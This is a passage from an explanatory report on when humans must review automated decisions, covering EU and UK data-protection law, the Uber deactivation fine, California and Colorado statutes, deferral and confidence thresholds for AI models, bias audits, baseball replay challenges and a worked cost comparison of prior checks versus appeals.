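The first argument is convincing about real-time review. If a human has already considered a case properly, requiring another to approve the decision before it takes effect would usually add delay for little benefit. The argument is much less convincing about appeals, because an appellant can supply a fact that neither the software nor the first human had. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court required a hearing even though officials had already considered each case without any software. The recipients needed a hearing because of what they stood to lose and the chance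 of a mistake, and both remain when a human makes the decision.

The reviewer's method should depend on the technology's part in the decision. If software alone rejected an applicant, the reviewer should begin by checking its data and whether its rule makes sense for that applicant. If a manager decided after seeing a score, a different person should read the application with the score hidden, because someone who sees the same score may make the same mistake.

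## What current laws require before a decision and what they leave to appeal

By mid-2027, an Uber driver in Paris, a warehouse employee in Fresno and a mortgage applicant in Denver should all have some legal right to human review when software contributes to a decision against them. The driver and the warehouse employee should get that review before the decision takes effect, while the mortgage applicant will have to ask for it after the bank has refused her.

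Most laws that require human review before a decision takes effect deal with one kind of decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, protects people who find work through apps. California's SB 1120 concerns health insurers that refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, and its SB 947 concerns employers that discipline or dismiss staff. Article 22 of the GDPR covers significant decisions of every kind, but it has broad exceptions.

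| Law | When a human must act | Decisions covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(1) | Before, unless an exception applies | Significant decisions that would otherwise be solely automated | In force since 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive | Before | Restricting, suspending or ending a platform worker's account | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| California SB 1120 | Before | Refusing, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | In force since January 2025 |
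| California SB 947 | Before | Disciplining or dismissing an employee | Signed, applies from 1 July 2027 |
| GDPR Article 22(3) | After, on request | Automated decisions allowed by contract or consent | In force since 2018 |
| UK GDPR Article 22C | After, on request | Most significant solely automated decisions | In force since February 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | After, on request | Adverse decisions that software materially influenced | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
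| California privacy rules | After, on request, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Significant decisions without human involvement | Apply from 1 January 2027 |

Canada's directive, which reserves the final decision for a human at its two highest levels, belongs with the first four.

### Europe's prohibition and its exceptions

The word "solely" in Article 22 implies when human review must happen, although the article doesn't mention timing. If software suspends an account on Monday and an employee first reviews the case on Thursday, the suspension was solely automated for three days, whatever the employee then does. Unless an exception applies, a company must therefore involve a human meaningfully before a significant decision takes effect.

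The exceptions allow human review to come after the decision. A company can automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, or if the person gives explicit consent. In both cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The scope of the contract exception depends on how "necessary" is interpreted. European guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist, so an applicant rejected by the software may have to request human review afterwards.

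The remaining exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22(3) does not apply to it, so the article itself doesn't guarantee human intervention, though the regulation's preamble calls for it. A benefit claimant's protection may therefore depend on how carefully her parliament wrote the statute, although she is probably the person least able to wait.

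The exceptions are narrower when a decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A company or agency can then automate the decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs safeguards in either case.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked its European drivers' driving and customer ratings. When the software flagged possible fraud, it suspended the driver's account. It looked for behavior such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts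 were closed.

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed a collective complaint with the French data protection regulator on behalf of 171 Uber drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, had helped drivers seek data on the decisions about them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

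The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber three times over the same complaint. The first fine, in December 2023, was €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly. The second, in July 2024, was €290 million for sending drivers' data outside the EU. The third, in a decision dated 17 August 2026, was €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two breaches, one of the prohibition in Article 22 and one of the duty to tell drivers about automated decisions.

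Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, as saying that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention". On the regulators' account, the case therefore doesn't raise the usual question of whether an employee really considered the file or merely clicked a button.

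Uber disputes part of that account. It told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 drivers deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports that Uber said it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automation alone, which would suggest that it once did. Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and the Dutch authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

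The figure of 126 covers only one ground for deactivation in one year and excludes temporary suspensions. According to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026), the authority has not published its own total, so it is hard to judge how many drivers lost income. Uber's point that suspensions were brief is a reasonable argument for a smaller fine. But it also supports requiring human review before a suspension takes effect, because a brief suspension is usually over before anyone could hear an appeal.

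Verdier's statement is broader than Article 22. If Uber had shown that automatic suspension was necessary to perform its contracts with drivers, it could lawfully have suspended them first and provided human review afterwards. Neither the European Data Protection Board nor CNIL mentions whether Uber argued this. The argument would have been hard to make for permanent deactivations over persistently low ratings, because these build up slowly and a manager would have had time to read them. It is more plausible for suspected fraud in progress.

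European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. By Rijo's calculation, Uber's fine was about 1.85% of its 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR. Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that the courts had not yet made a final decision. Sterling points out that courts often reduce or reverse such fines. The fine doesn't compensate any driver, so PersonalData.io is preparing a class action.

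### What the Platform Work Directive adds for drivers

The Platform Work Directive removes the exceptions for drivers like these. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, or any other equally detrimental decision. A platform can't avoid this by obtaining consent or pointing to its contract. The rule applies to self-employed drivers as well as employees, and to short suspensions.

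Platforms must have enough staff for this oversight, train them and give them authority to override the software. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. Such rules would help assessors like those in the Dutch regulator's insurance example, whose employer discouraged them from overruling the algorithm.

The directive also lets workers request a review after a decision. The platform must give the worker written reasons for a restriction, suspension or termination no later than the day it takes effect, and the worker can discuss them with a contact person at the platform. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation.

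One objection is that some suspensions are urgent. If passengers report at three in the morning that a driver seems drunk, the platform needs someone on duty who can suspend him. A company of Uber's size can easily arrange this, but it could be expensive for a small courier app. Automatically pausing the account for a few minutes until someone responds might be a sensible compromise, though it probably would not fit the directive's wording.

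Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and still has to rely on the GDPR.

### Doctors and medical necessity in California

SB 1120 lets health insurers use software to process requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software can still approve requests, so an insurer's doctors can spend their time on proposed refusals.

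These requirements address the central problem in the Cigna dispute, that its doctors may have known very little about each patient. SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case. To check whether an insurer complies, a regulator would need to know which records the doctor opened.

Insurers use "retrospective review" to mean deciding after treatment whether to pay for it. If a doctor examines the claim before the insurer refuses payment, the human check still comes before the adverse decision, even though the treatment is over.

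A patient also needs the doctor to decide quickly. When SB 1120 passed, the statute it amended gave insurers five working days to decide an ordinary request once they had the necessary information, 72 hours for an urgent one, and 30 days for treatment already given. An insurer that wants to end treatment already under way must first notify the treating doctor and wait until that doctor has agreed to a suitable care plan. The patient keeps the treatment in the meantime, so the rule works like a short stay of the decision.

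If the insurer's doctor refuses the request, the patient can still complain to the insurer and then seek an independent medical review through the state. SB 1120 therefore adds an earlier check without removing the appeal. Its main gap is that it generally doesn't protect Californians in Medicare Advantage or in the health plans that many big employers fund themselves, because federal law largely governs those plans. It doesn't cover the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals that KFF counted for 2024.

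### What SB 947 requires before a dismissal

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described the bill as the first of its kind in the United States. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human can't corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

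*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. It denied that it fired people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. Under SB 947, the option to override, a "switch" in Baum and Laux's terms, would not be enough. An employer relying on such a system in California would need a human to corroborate each dismissal, which Baum and Laux would call a "gate".

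The corroboration requirement is weak because the human may rely on the same data the software used. Supervisors' evaluations, personnel files and interviews count as corroboration, but so does "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS means automated decision system). Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing an employee whose scanner was idle for 90 minutes. A manager sees the 90 idle minutes in the scanner log and confirms the recommendation. If the scanner was broken, the manager has repeated the software's mistake. HMRC's temporary staff could have "corroborated" the Belfast parent's absence in the same way, by looking again at her flights.

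An earlier, stronger version of the bill required an independent investigation by a human reviewer, according to a June 2026 analysis from the California Legislature. A manager conducting one would be more likely to ask the employee about the scanner. The final text also doesn't require the person who corroborates the decision to have any training.

Amendments also narrowed who the bill covers. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that they replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed "deactivation" from the decisions covered, although the word remains in the enforcement section, apparently by mistake. California generally treats drivers for apps such as Uber as independent contractors, so SB 947 will probably not help someone in the position of the French complainants. It excludes job applicants because it covers only discipline and dismissal. Employees can lose its protection if their union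 signs a collective agreement that expressly waives it, sets out their pay and conditions, and protects them from algorithmic management. The bill also exempts some federally regulated aircraft and defence work.

SB 947 gives the employee no right to have the decision reconsidered. When she is dismissed, she receives a notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output. She also gets a contact and can request a description of her data that the system used. No one has to hear her side before she is dismissed. The governor vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, objecting to its notification requirements, and SmarterArticles reports that advance notice was the main thing supporters gave up to get SB 947 signed. A public employee with a legal right to keep her job would still have the chance to respond that the Supreme Court required in *Loudermill*,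 but most private employees would not.

Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it either did not rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. This helps employees, who can't see how the manager decided. The state's Labor Commissioner can also order temporary relief to "maintain the status quo" during an investigation, which might keep someone in work. But employees can't sue under the law themselves, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. At one violation each, an employer would owe $63,000 in civil penalties for 126 unlawful dismissals, though a court can add punitive damages.

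### How long review can take afterwards

An appeal is more useful when the person learns about the decision promptly and gets a quick answer.

| Law | When the person must receive notice or reasons | Time to answer a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | By the day the decision takes effect | Two weeks |
| GDPR | No fixed deadline after each decision | One month, or three for complex requests |
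| UK GDPR | No fixed deadline after each decision | One month, or three for complex requests, in the ICO's draft |
| Colorado | Within 30 days after the decision | None in the act, 45 days in the August draft rules |

None of the four automatically suspends the decision while a human reconsiders it. The GDPR comes close when facts are disputed, because a person who contests the accuracy of her data can require the company to restrict use of the data while it checks them. This may stop the company from basing a new decision on a wrong entry, but it doesn't clearly require the company to resume a payment it has already stopped.

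Article 22(3) of the GDPR doesn't describe the reviewer's powers. Under European guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data and anything the person affected has added. Considering what the person adds matters most for an appeal, which often depends on a fact the software didn't have.

Britain's Article 22C requires similar safeguards but covers many more automated decisions. In most cases, a British bank can automate a loan refusal if it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and provides the safeguards. It doesn't have to show that automation was necessary for a contract or that the customer explicitly consented. The bank has to provide human review only if the customer asks for it.

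Britain still applies the older, stricter approach to decisions that use sensitive data. For example, before an agency can automate a disability benefit decision that uses health information, it needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual or legal basis. The use of sensitive data is a fairly good sign that a mistake may be serious, but it misses some cases. Stopping a tenant's housing support, for instance, could do her great harm without involving any sensitive data.

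British police can withhold these safeguards for their own automated decisions for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect does not have to ask for this review and may not know about the decision. Such a rule would also suit a benefits agency whose claimants often don't open their letters.

### Colorado's review "to the extent commercially reasonable"

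Colorado's act sets a low threshold for how much the software must contribute to a decision, so many people will qualify for a human review. The act requires companies to tell people beforehand that they use such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse outcome, a company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and to explain how to request more information, correct personal data and obtain a human review.

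The act requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase it doesn't define. An employer with 5,000 rejected applicants might argue that reviewing them all would be unreasonable. Judging by the figures on appeals, far fewer would probably ask for review, so the cost should be much lower. But an applicant can't easily check the employer's argument, because she doesn't know how many others have asked.

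The act sets no deadline for the review, but the state's August 2026 draft rules would give companies 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. Companies would also have to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime when possible and use an independent reviewer when feasible.

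Suppose a bank in Denver refuses a mortgage on 1 March. It has until 31 March to send the notice. If the applicant asks for a review on 5 April, the August draft would give the bank until 20 May to finish it, 80 days after the refusal. By then the seller will probably have found another buyer. The proposed stay would also do little for the applicant, though it would help an employee who would otherwise lose her job.

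These rules are not yet final, and the Colorado Attorney General accepted comments on them until at least 26 October. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill asked for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending, and for reviewers' considerations to be recorded at the time. Thornhill also said companies should give specific reasons, because an applicant who learns only that an employer considered her "employment information" has nothing to check. If the employer tells her that its records show four months of relevant experience when the job requires twelve, she can point out the job it missed.

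The right to correct data doesn't cover predictions and scores. A borrower can have a wrong debt removed from her record, but she can't demand a different score by arguing that the model is unfair. She would have to raise that objection in the human review, where the reviewer can override the decision.

The act's exceptions cover some of the cases in which automated decisions have done the most harm. Its definition of "consequential decision" excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technologies, including legally required monitoring and reporting controls. Read broadly, this would exempt a system like Michigan's MiDAS, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Lawmakers have a good reason not to make companies explain their fraud checks to fraudsters, but that doesn't justify denying human review to someone wrongly accused, and a separate clause already protects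 the confidentiality of legally required fraud-prevention programmes.

The act also exempts most health insurers and hospitals, except as employers, because federal health privacy law already covers them. A patient in Colorado therefore gets no review under the act when software contributes to a refusal of treatment, whereas SB 1120 would require a doctor to decide for many patients in California. Schools and universities can use their existing procedures for correcting records and hearing appeals.

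Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation that can still be fixed, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for enforcement in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is a very small staff for a law covering jobs, homes, loans and public benefits throughout the state, so most people will depend on companies' willingness to comply. The start date is also not entirely settled. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that it faced a pending legal challenge from x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company.

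### A human appeal in place of an opt-out

Under California's privacy rules, a business that uses software to make a significant decision without human involvement must normally notify the person before the decision and let her opt out. If she opts out before the business starts using the software on her, it may not do so. The business has 15 working days to stop if she opts out later.

A business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer. According to myctrl.tools' *7221(b)(1)(A)*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it, consider any supporting information the appellant submits, and have the authority to change the decision. The business must explain how to appeal and make it easy to submit supporting information.

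The business chooses which of these rights to offer. It will often prefer the appeal, because few people appeal and it can use the software on everyone first. An appeal is also better for some people, because they can wait for the result, whereas an opt-out requires them to predict that the software will treat them badly. Someone who is refused a loan loses little by waiting if she can easily try again next month. But nothing in the reviewer's duties requires a landlord to keep a flat empty during an appeal, so a prospective tenant who is given an appeal instead of an opt-out may have nowhere to live even if the decision is corrected.

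A business need not offer an opt-out, or an appeal in its place, when it uses software solely to assess how well an applicant would perform at work or on a course. It must make sure that the software works for this purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay. An employer in California could therefore use software to reject an applicant without owing her a human review under the privacy rules, so it is especially important that someone tests whether the software works.

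Dismissal is not among these exceptions, so the privacy rules will overlap with SB 947 from July 2027. The privacy rules apply only when human involvement falls short of their definition, which requires someone to analyse the output along with any other relevant information. A manager who satisfies SB 947 by looking again at the scanner log may fail that test, and the employer would then have to offer the employee an opt-out or an appeal. If the manager also reads her file, considers her explanation and has the authority to keep her on, the decision falls outside the privacy rules and she has no right to appeal under them.

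### Pending changes in Europe

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to EU technology laws, known as the digital omnibus. One amendment would rewrite Article 22 to list when companies may automate significant decisions. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would weaken the most obvious objection to automatic loan refusals, that banks long relied on loan officers to make these decisions. People would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. This part of the omnibus does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, so Article 22 keeps its original wording.

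The omnibus has had more effect on the EU's AI Act, whose duties on human oversight of high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. These systems include many used in recruitment, credit and public benefits. Under an agreement that the European Parliament and the member states reached in May 2026, the duties will instead apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

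The delay has a limited effect on individual decisions, because the AI Act doesn't generally require anyone to check each one. It requires organisations to assign competent people to oversee these systems, and those people must be able to override an output. Remote biometric identification is an exception, since two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A job applicant rejected by software in 2027 will still depend mainly on Article 22.

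Recruitment is also the subject of the European Data Protection Board's coordinated action for 2027, in which national regulators examine the same topic in their own countries. They may well find, as the ICO did in Britain, that employers have automated more decisions than they realise.

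## Choosing a trigger for review, with a worked calculation

Colorado's act gives a rejected mortgage applicant a human review if she asks for one. California's SB 1120 requires a doctor to make every refusal that is based on medical necessity. Both laws set a trigger, the event that brings a human into a case. An organisation that is free to choose its trigger has at least six options, and each misses some errors.

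| Trigger | When the human usually acts | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The person asks | After | Errors nobody challenges, often because the person doesn't know about them |
| Every adverse decision | Before | Approvals that are wrong or too small |
| High stakes | Before | Small losses, even when they are common or hit someone with no savings |
| Low model confidence | Before | Errors the software makes confidently |
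| A flag from a bias check | Before or after | Errors unrelated to bias, and bias the check doesn't test for |
| Random sampling | Before or after | Nearly everything outside the sample |

Reviewing every adverse decision can still miss people whom the software harms while approving their claims. If it awards £200 a month to a claimant who is owed £400, her claim counts as approved, so no official reviews it.

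Random sampling corrects few errors, but it shows how common they are without much work. Suppose software refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly, and a reviewer who never makes mistakes examines 200 refusals chosen at random. She will find about 10 wrong ones and leave 490 in place. The agency can estimate its error rate at 5%, give or take three percentage points. But she can easily miss a rare fault. If a bug affects one refusal in 1,000, there is about an 82% chance that her sample contains no example of it.

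### Sending uncertain cases to a human

Many models attach a probability to each answer, so an organisation can have its staff review the cases where that probability is low. C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, worked out the best cut-off in papers from 1957 and 1970.

Say a wrong decision costs £600 and human review costs £30 per case. If the software has a 90% chance of being right, letting it decide has an expected cost of £60 (10% of £600), so human review is cheaper. At 98%, the expected cost is £12, so the software should decide. The two options cost the same at 95%. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) summarises the general rule, which is that the software should decide only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of a mistake.

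Chow's rule assumes that the human is always right, according to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023). A newer method, learning to defer, drops that assumption. Its standard version, described in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), sends a case to the human when the human is at least as likely as the model to be right.

The two rules can disagree. If software is 70% confident in its reading of a blurred payslip, but officials read such payslips correctly only 60% of the time, Chow's rule with a 95% cut-off sends the case to an official and learning to defer doesn't. If the software is 96% confident that a claimant has moved abroad, but officials with payroll records get such cases right 99% of the time, learning to defer sends the case to an official and Chow's rule doesn't. The second example shows an advantage of learning to defer,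 which takes account of the official's extra information. But it first requires collecting enough cases in which officials decided and the truth later came out.

Human accuracy also changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of cancer-free cases they correctly identified fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system tracks a person's recent results and adjusts how many cases it sends them. It outperformed versions that ignored time, but was tested only with simulated experts. A benefits office may not learn that an official was wrong until an appeal succeeds months later, so it would struggle to notice a short-term drop in accuracy.

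### Why confident errors get through both rules

Chow's rule sends a case to a human only if the software's confidence is below a threshold. Learning to defer sends a case only if the human is more likely to be right than the software, and hardly any official is reliable enough when the software is 99.5% confident. If the software is that confident but wrong, neither rule sends the case to a human.

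The Belfast parent's case shows how this can happen. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes why software should hand over ambiguous cases, where similar cases have different answers, and novel cases, which resemble little in the training data. Her flight out with no flight back would look like neither. A model would classify her as an ordinary emigrant unless its training data included enough parents who had come home by road.

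Researchers call such errors "unknown unknowns". *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) found them in software that predicts whether students will pass a course. Of two types of model with comparable accuracy, one made more confident errors than unconfident ones. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not have known that a confidence trigger worked much worse for one of them.

Language models can have the same problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, using 22,267 factual questions. After the training, errors made with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as common. In two of the models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, about a quarter of the answers at that level of confidence were wrong. Asking again often didn't help, because the trained models repeated the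 same false answer in 68.4% of these cases. These are small models answering trivia questions, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a larger model would be confidently wrong about a benefit claim.

But larger models have also given poor signals. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) let models keep or withdraw their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 94.3% of the answers it kept and 94.4% of those it withdrew, so its choices did not help identify errors. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 25.3% of the answers it kept and 98.6% of those it withdrew. An office that reviewed only DeepSeek-R1's withdrawn answers would have checked almost entirely correct work and released answers that were mostly wrong.

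An organisation can test for this by having staff check a random sample of the confident decisions and comparing the results with the stated confidence. It would have to repeat the test when its caseload changes because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, raw confidence can become unreliable on unfamiliar data. Better cut-offs may also help. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate cut-off for each kind of answer. But no cut-off can help if the model reports the same confidence for its right and wrong answers.

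### A bias check before or after the rejection

A bias check tests for a particular cause of error, however confident the software is. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes one that scores each candidate twice, the second time with sex, race and age group changed to those of the advantaged group and qualifications unchanged. If the outcome changes, the check flags the decision. In one example the score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

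An employer can run this check on each decision as the software makes it and send flagged cases to a human before any rejection becomes final. The employer can also audit a past period's decisions by running the check on them and ranking the flagged ones. Candidates flagged in an audit benefit only if the employer reopens their cases, and by then someone else may have the job.

Barach tested the method on a simple model trained on US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for being selected. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score found 55% of the harmed candidates, while a random review of the same size found 6%. But Barach counts a candidate as harmed when the second scoring turns a rejection into an acceptance, so an employer could find every harmed candidate by listing those reversals, which made up 0.9% of all decisions. The result shows that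 the check can direct reviewers to the cases it was built to find, but not how many wrongly rejected people it would find in a real company.

The check misses anyone whose rejection has another cause. If the software has left one of an applicant's previous jobs out of her record, both her scores are too low and no flag appears. The check also misses bias that works through characteristics nobody listed. Reversing all the flagged decisions raised women's selection rate from about 8% of men's to 45%, still well short of the 80% benchmark that American regulators use. Part of the remaining gap came from education and working hours, which the check treats as merit.

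Checks on whole groups have a different weakness. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that a fixed benchmark raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. If 2 of 8 older applicants advance, compared with 40% of everyone else, their rate is 62.5% of the others' and fails the 80% test. One more success would raise that ratio to 94%. A group of 10,000 with a 33% rate would pass, although 700 more of its members would advance at a 40% rate. Ferrara proposes a statistical test that adapts to group size.

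### Two challenges per team

Major League Baseball's 2026 season produced unusually complete data on a limited right to request review. A human makes the original decision and a machine reviews it, reversing the usual roles. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a ball or a strike. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call immediately, and a camera system gives the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

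Players made 10,557 challenges during the season and won 54% of them, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of theirs, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Catchers probably did best because they have the clearest view of where the ball arrives.

The cameras track every pitch, so researchers can also count the errors that nobody challenged, which is rarely possible with benefits or insurance decisions. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for games up to 24 August. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and the team still had a challenge, the batting side challenged roughly 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding side 31% to 65%. Players with one challenge left behaved much like players with two, except when success looked likely, so saving challenges for later explains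 little of this. Their choices were tied more to what they could see than to the pitch's exact position.

These professionals can get a free ruling within seconds by tapping their helmets, yet they still let many errors stand. A claimant looking at an unexplained score has much less information for judging whether it is wrong.

Letting people keep a challenge that succeeds is a good way to discourage weak requests without penalising strong ones. An agency could imitate this with a fee that it refunds to people who win, but a claimant whose payment has stopped may not have the money to pay it. Losing a challenge also matters less to a baseball team, which has many more calls ahead of it, than to a claimant, who may have only this one decision.

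Successful challenges did not clearly produce lasting improvement either. Umpires tended to adjust their calls near the corrected edge for the rest of the game, but Lee and colleagues could not detect the adjustment in the next game. An agency that hopes to use appeals to improve later decisions would need someone to change the software.

### Comparing a prior check with an appeal

The following comparison is an illustration with invented numbers. It concerns an agency that must choose between checking every proposed refusal and reviewing refusals only on appeal. It uses six quantities:

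- *e* is the share of the software's refusals that are wrong
- *L* is what a wronged person loses if nobody ever corrects the refusal
- *I* is the part of *L* that she loses before an appeal succeeds and does not get back
- *q* is the share of wrong refusals that a prior check catches
- *a* is the chance that a wronged person appeals
- *r* is the chance that her appeal succeeds

A prior check saves a wronged person the whole of *L* if it catches the error, so on average it saves *qL*. An appeal can save only *L* − *I*, and only if she appeals and wins, so on average it saves *ar*(*L* − *I*). Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by the share of refusals that are wrong gives the advantage of the prior check for each refusal:

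*e*[*qL* − *ar*(*L* − *I*)]

The prior check is better when this exceeds its extra cost per case, which is the cost of the check minus what the agency would have spent on appeals. If a check costs £60 and appeals would have cost an average of £10 per refusal, the extra cost is £50.

Take a benefit of £400 a month that should have continued for another 15 months, so *L* is £6,000. An appeal takes six months and the agency doesn't backdate the payments, so *I* is £2,400. Let *e* be 0.05, *q* 0.6, *a* 0.2 and *r* 0.8.

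Out of 1,000 refusals, 50 are wrong. Checking refusals before they take effect catches 30 of the 50 and saves the people affected £180,000. With appeals alone, 10 of the 50 people wrongly refused appeal and 8 win, which saves those 8 £28,800. The difference is £151,200, or £151.20 per refusal. That is about three times the extra cost, so the agency should check first.

| Change to the example | Advantage of checking first, per refusal | Better choice if the extra cost is £50 |
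|---|---|---|
| None | £151.20 | Check first |
| The prior check catches only 10% of errors | £1.20 | Appeal |
| *L* is £300 and *I* is £120 | £7.56 | Appeal |
| The agency backdates everything and the wait does no other harm | £132.00 | Check first |
| Every wronged person appeals | £36.00 | Appeal |

A reviewer who catches few errors removes almost all of the advantage. With the other numbers unchanged, she has to catch at least 26% of the errors to justify the cost, so it is worth testing reviewers, for instance with planted errors, before paying for a check on every case.

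The last two rows are more surprising. Full back pay reduces the advantage by only £19.20, although interim harm is the usual reason for reviewing before a decision takes effect. Most of the advantage in this example comes from the 40 out of every 50 wronged people who never appeal. If more than about 90% of them appealed, appeals alone would be enough, even with a six-month wait. An agency that can't afford prior checks should therefore make appealing as easy as possible.

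### Where materiality and substantiality enter

Materiality affects both *L* and *I*. The size of the loss determines *L*, while reversibility, urgency and the person's savings mainly affect *I*. Alternatives can reduce both. If *I* stays at 40% of *L* and nothing else changes, checking first is worthwhile when *L* is above roughly £2,000. An agency could use a figure like that as its stakes threshold.

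The formula has no variable for substantiality, meaning how large a part the technology played in the decision. If software and an official each wrongly refuse 5% of claims and the other numbers match, the result is the same for both. The technology's part matters because it can change those numbers. Suppose an official has already studied each file and removed three-fifths of the errors, so *e* falls to 0.02. If a second reviewer catches 60% of the remaining errors, her review is worth £60.48 per case, slightly more than it costs. If she has only the same file and catches 10%, it is worth £0.48. Software can also lower the chance of a successful appeal, because a claimant who can't understand a score is less likely to challenge it and less able to argue against it if she does.

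The formula reduces to Chow's rule when the reviewer catches every error (*q* = 1) and nobody appeals (*a* = 0). The agency should then check any decision for which *eL* exceeds the extra cost, where *e* is the software's chance of being wrong in that case. With the original numbers for reviewers and appeals, an official should review any £6,000 refusal in which the software is less than about 98.3% confident, but a £300 refusal only if confidence is below about 67%. With a single confidence threshold, the agency would therefore review too many small cases or too few large ones. These calculations assume that the stated confidence is accurate.

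A trigger can also save money by separating likely errors from the rest. Suppose a flag picks out 100 of the 1,000 refusals, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Each check costs £50, and checking a flagged case is worth £907. The other 900 refusals include 20 wrong ones, so checking each of those is worth £67, which is still more than it costs. At these stakes, the agency shouldn't limit its checks to flagged cases unless the flag is considerably better than this one.

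### What the formula leaves out

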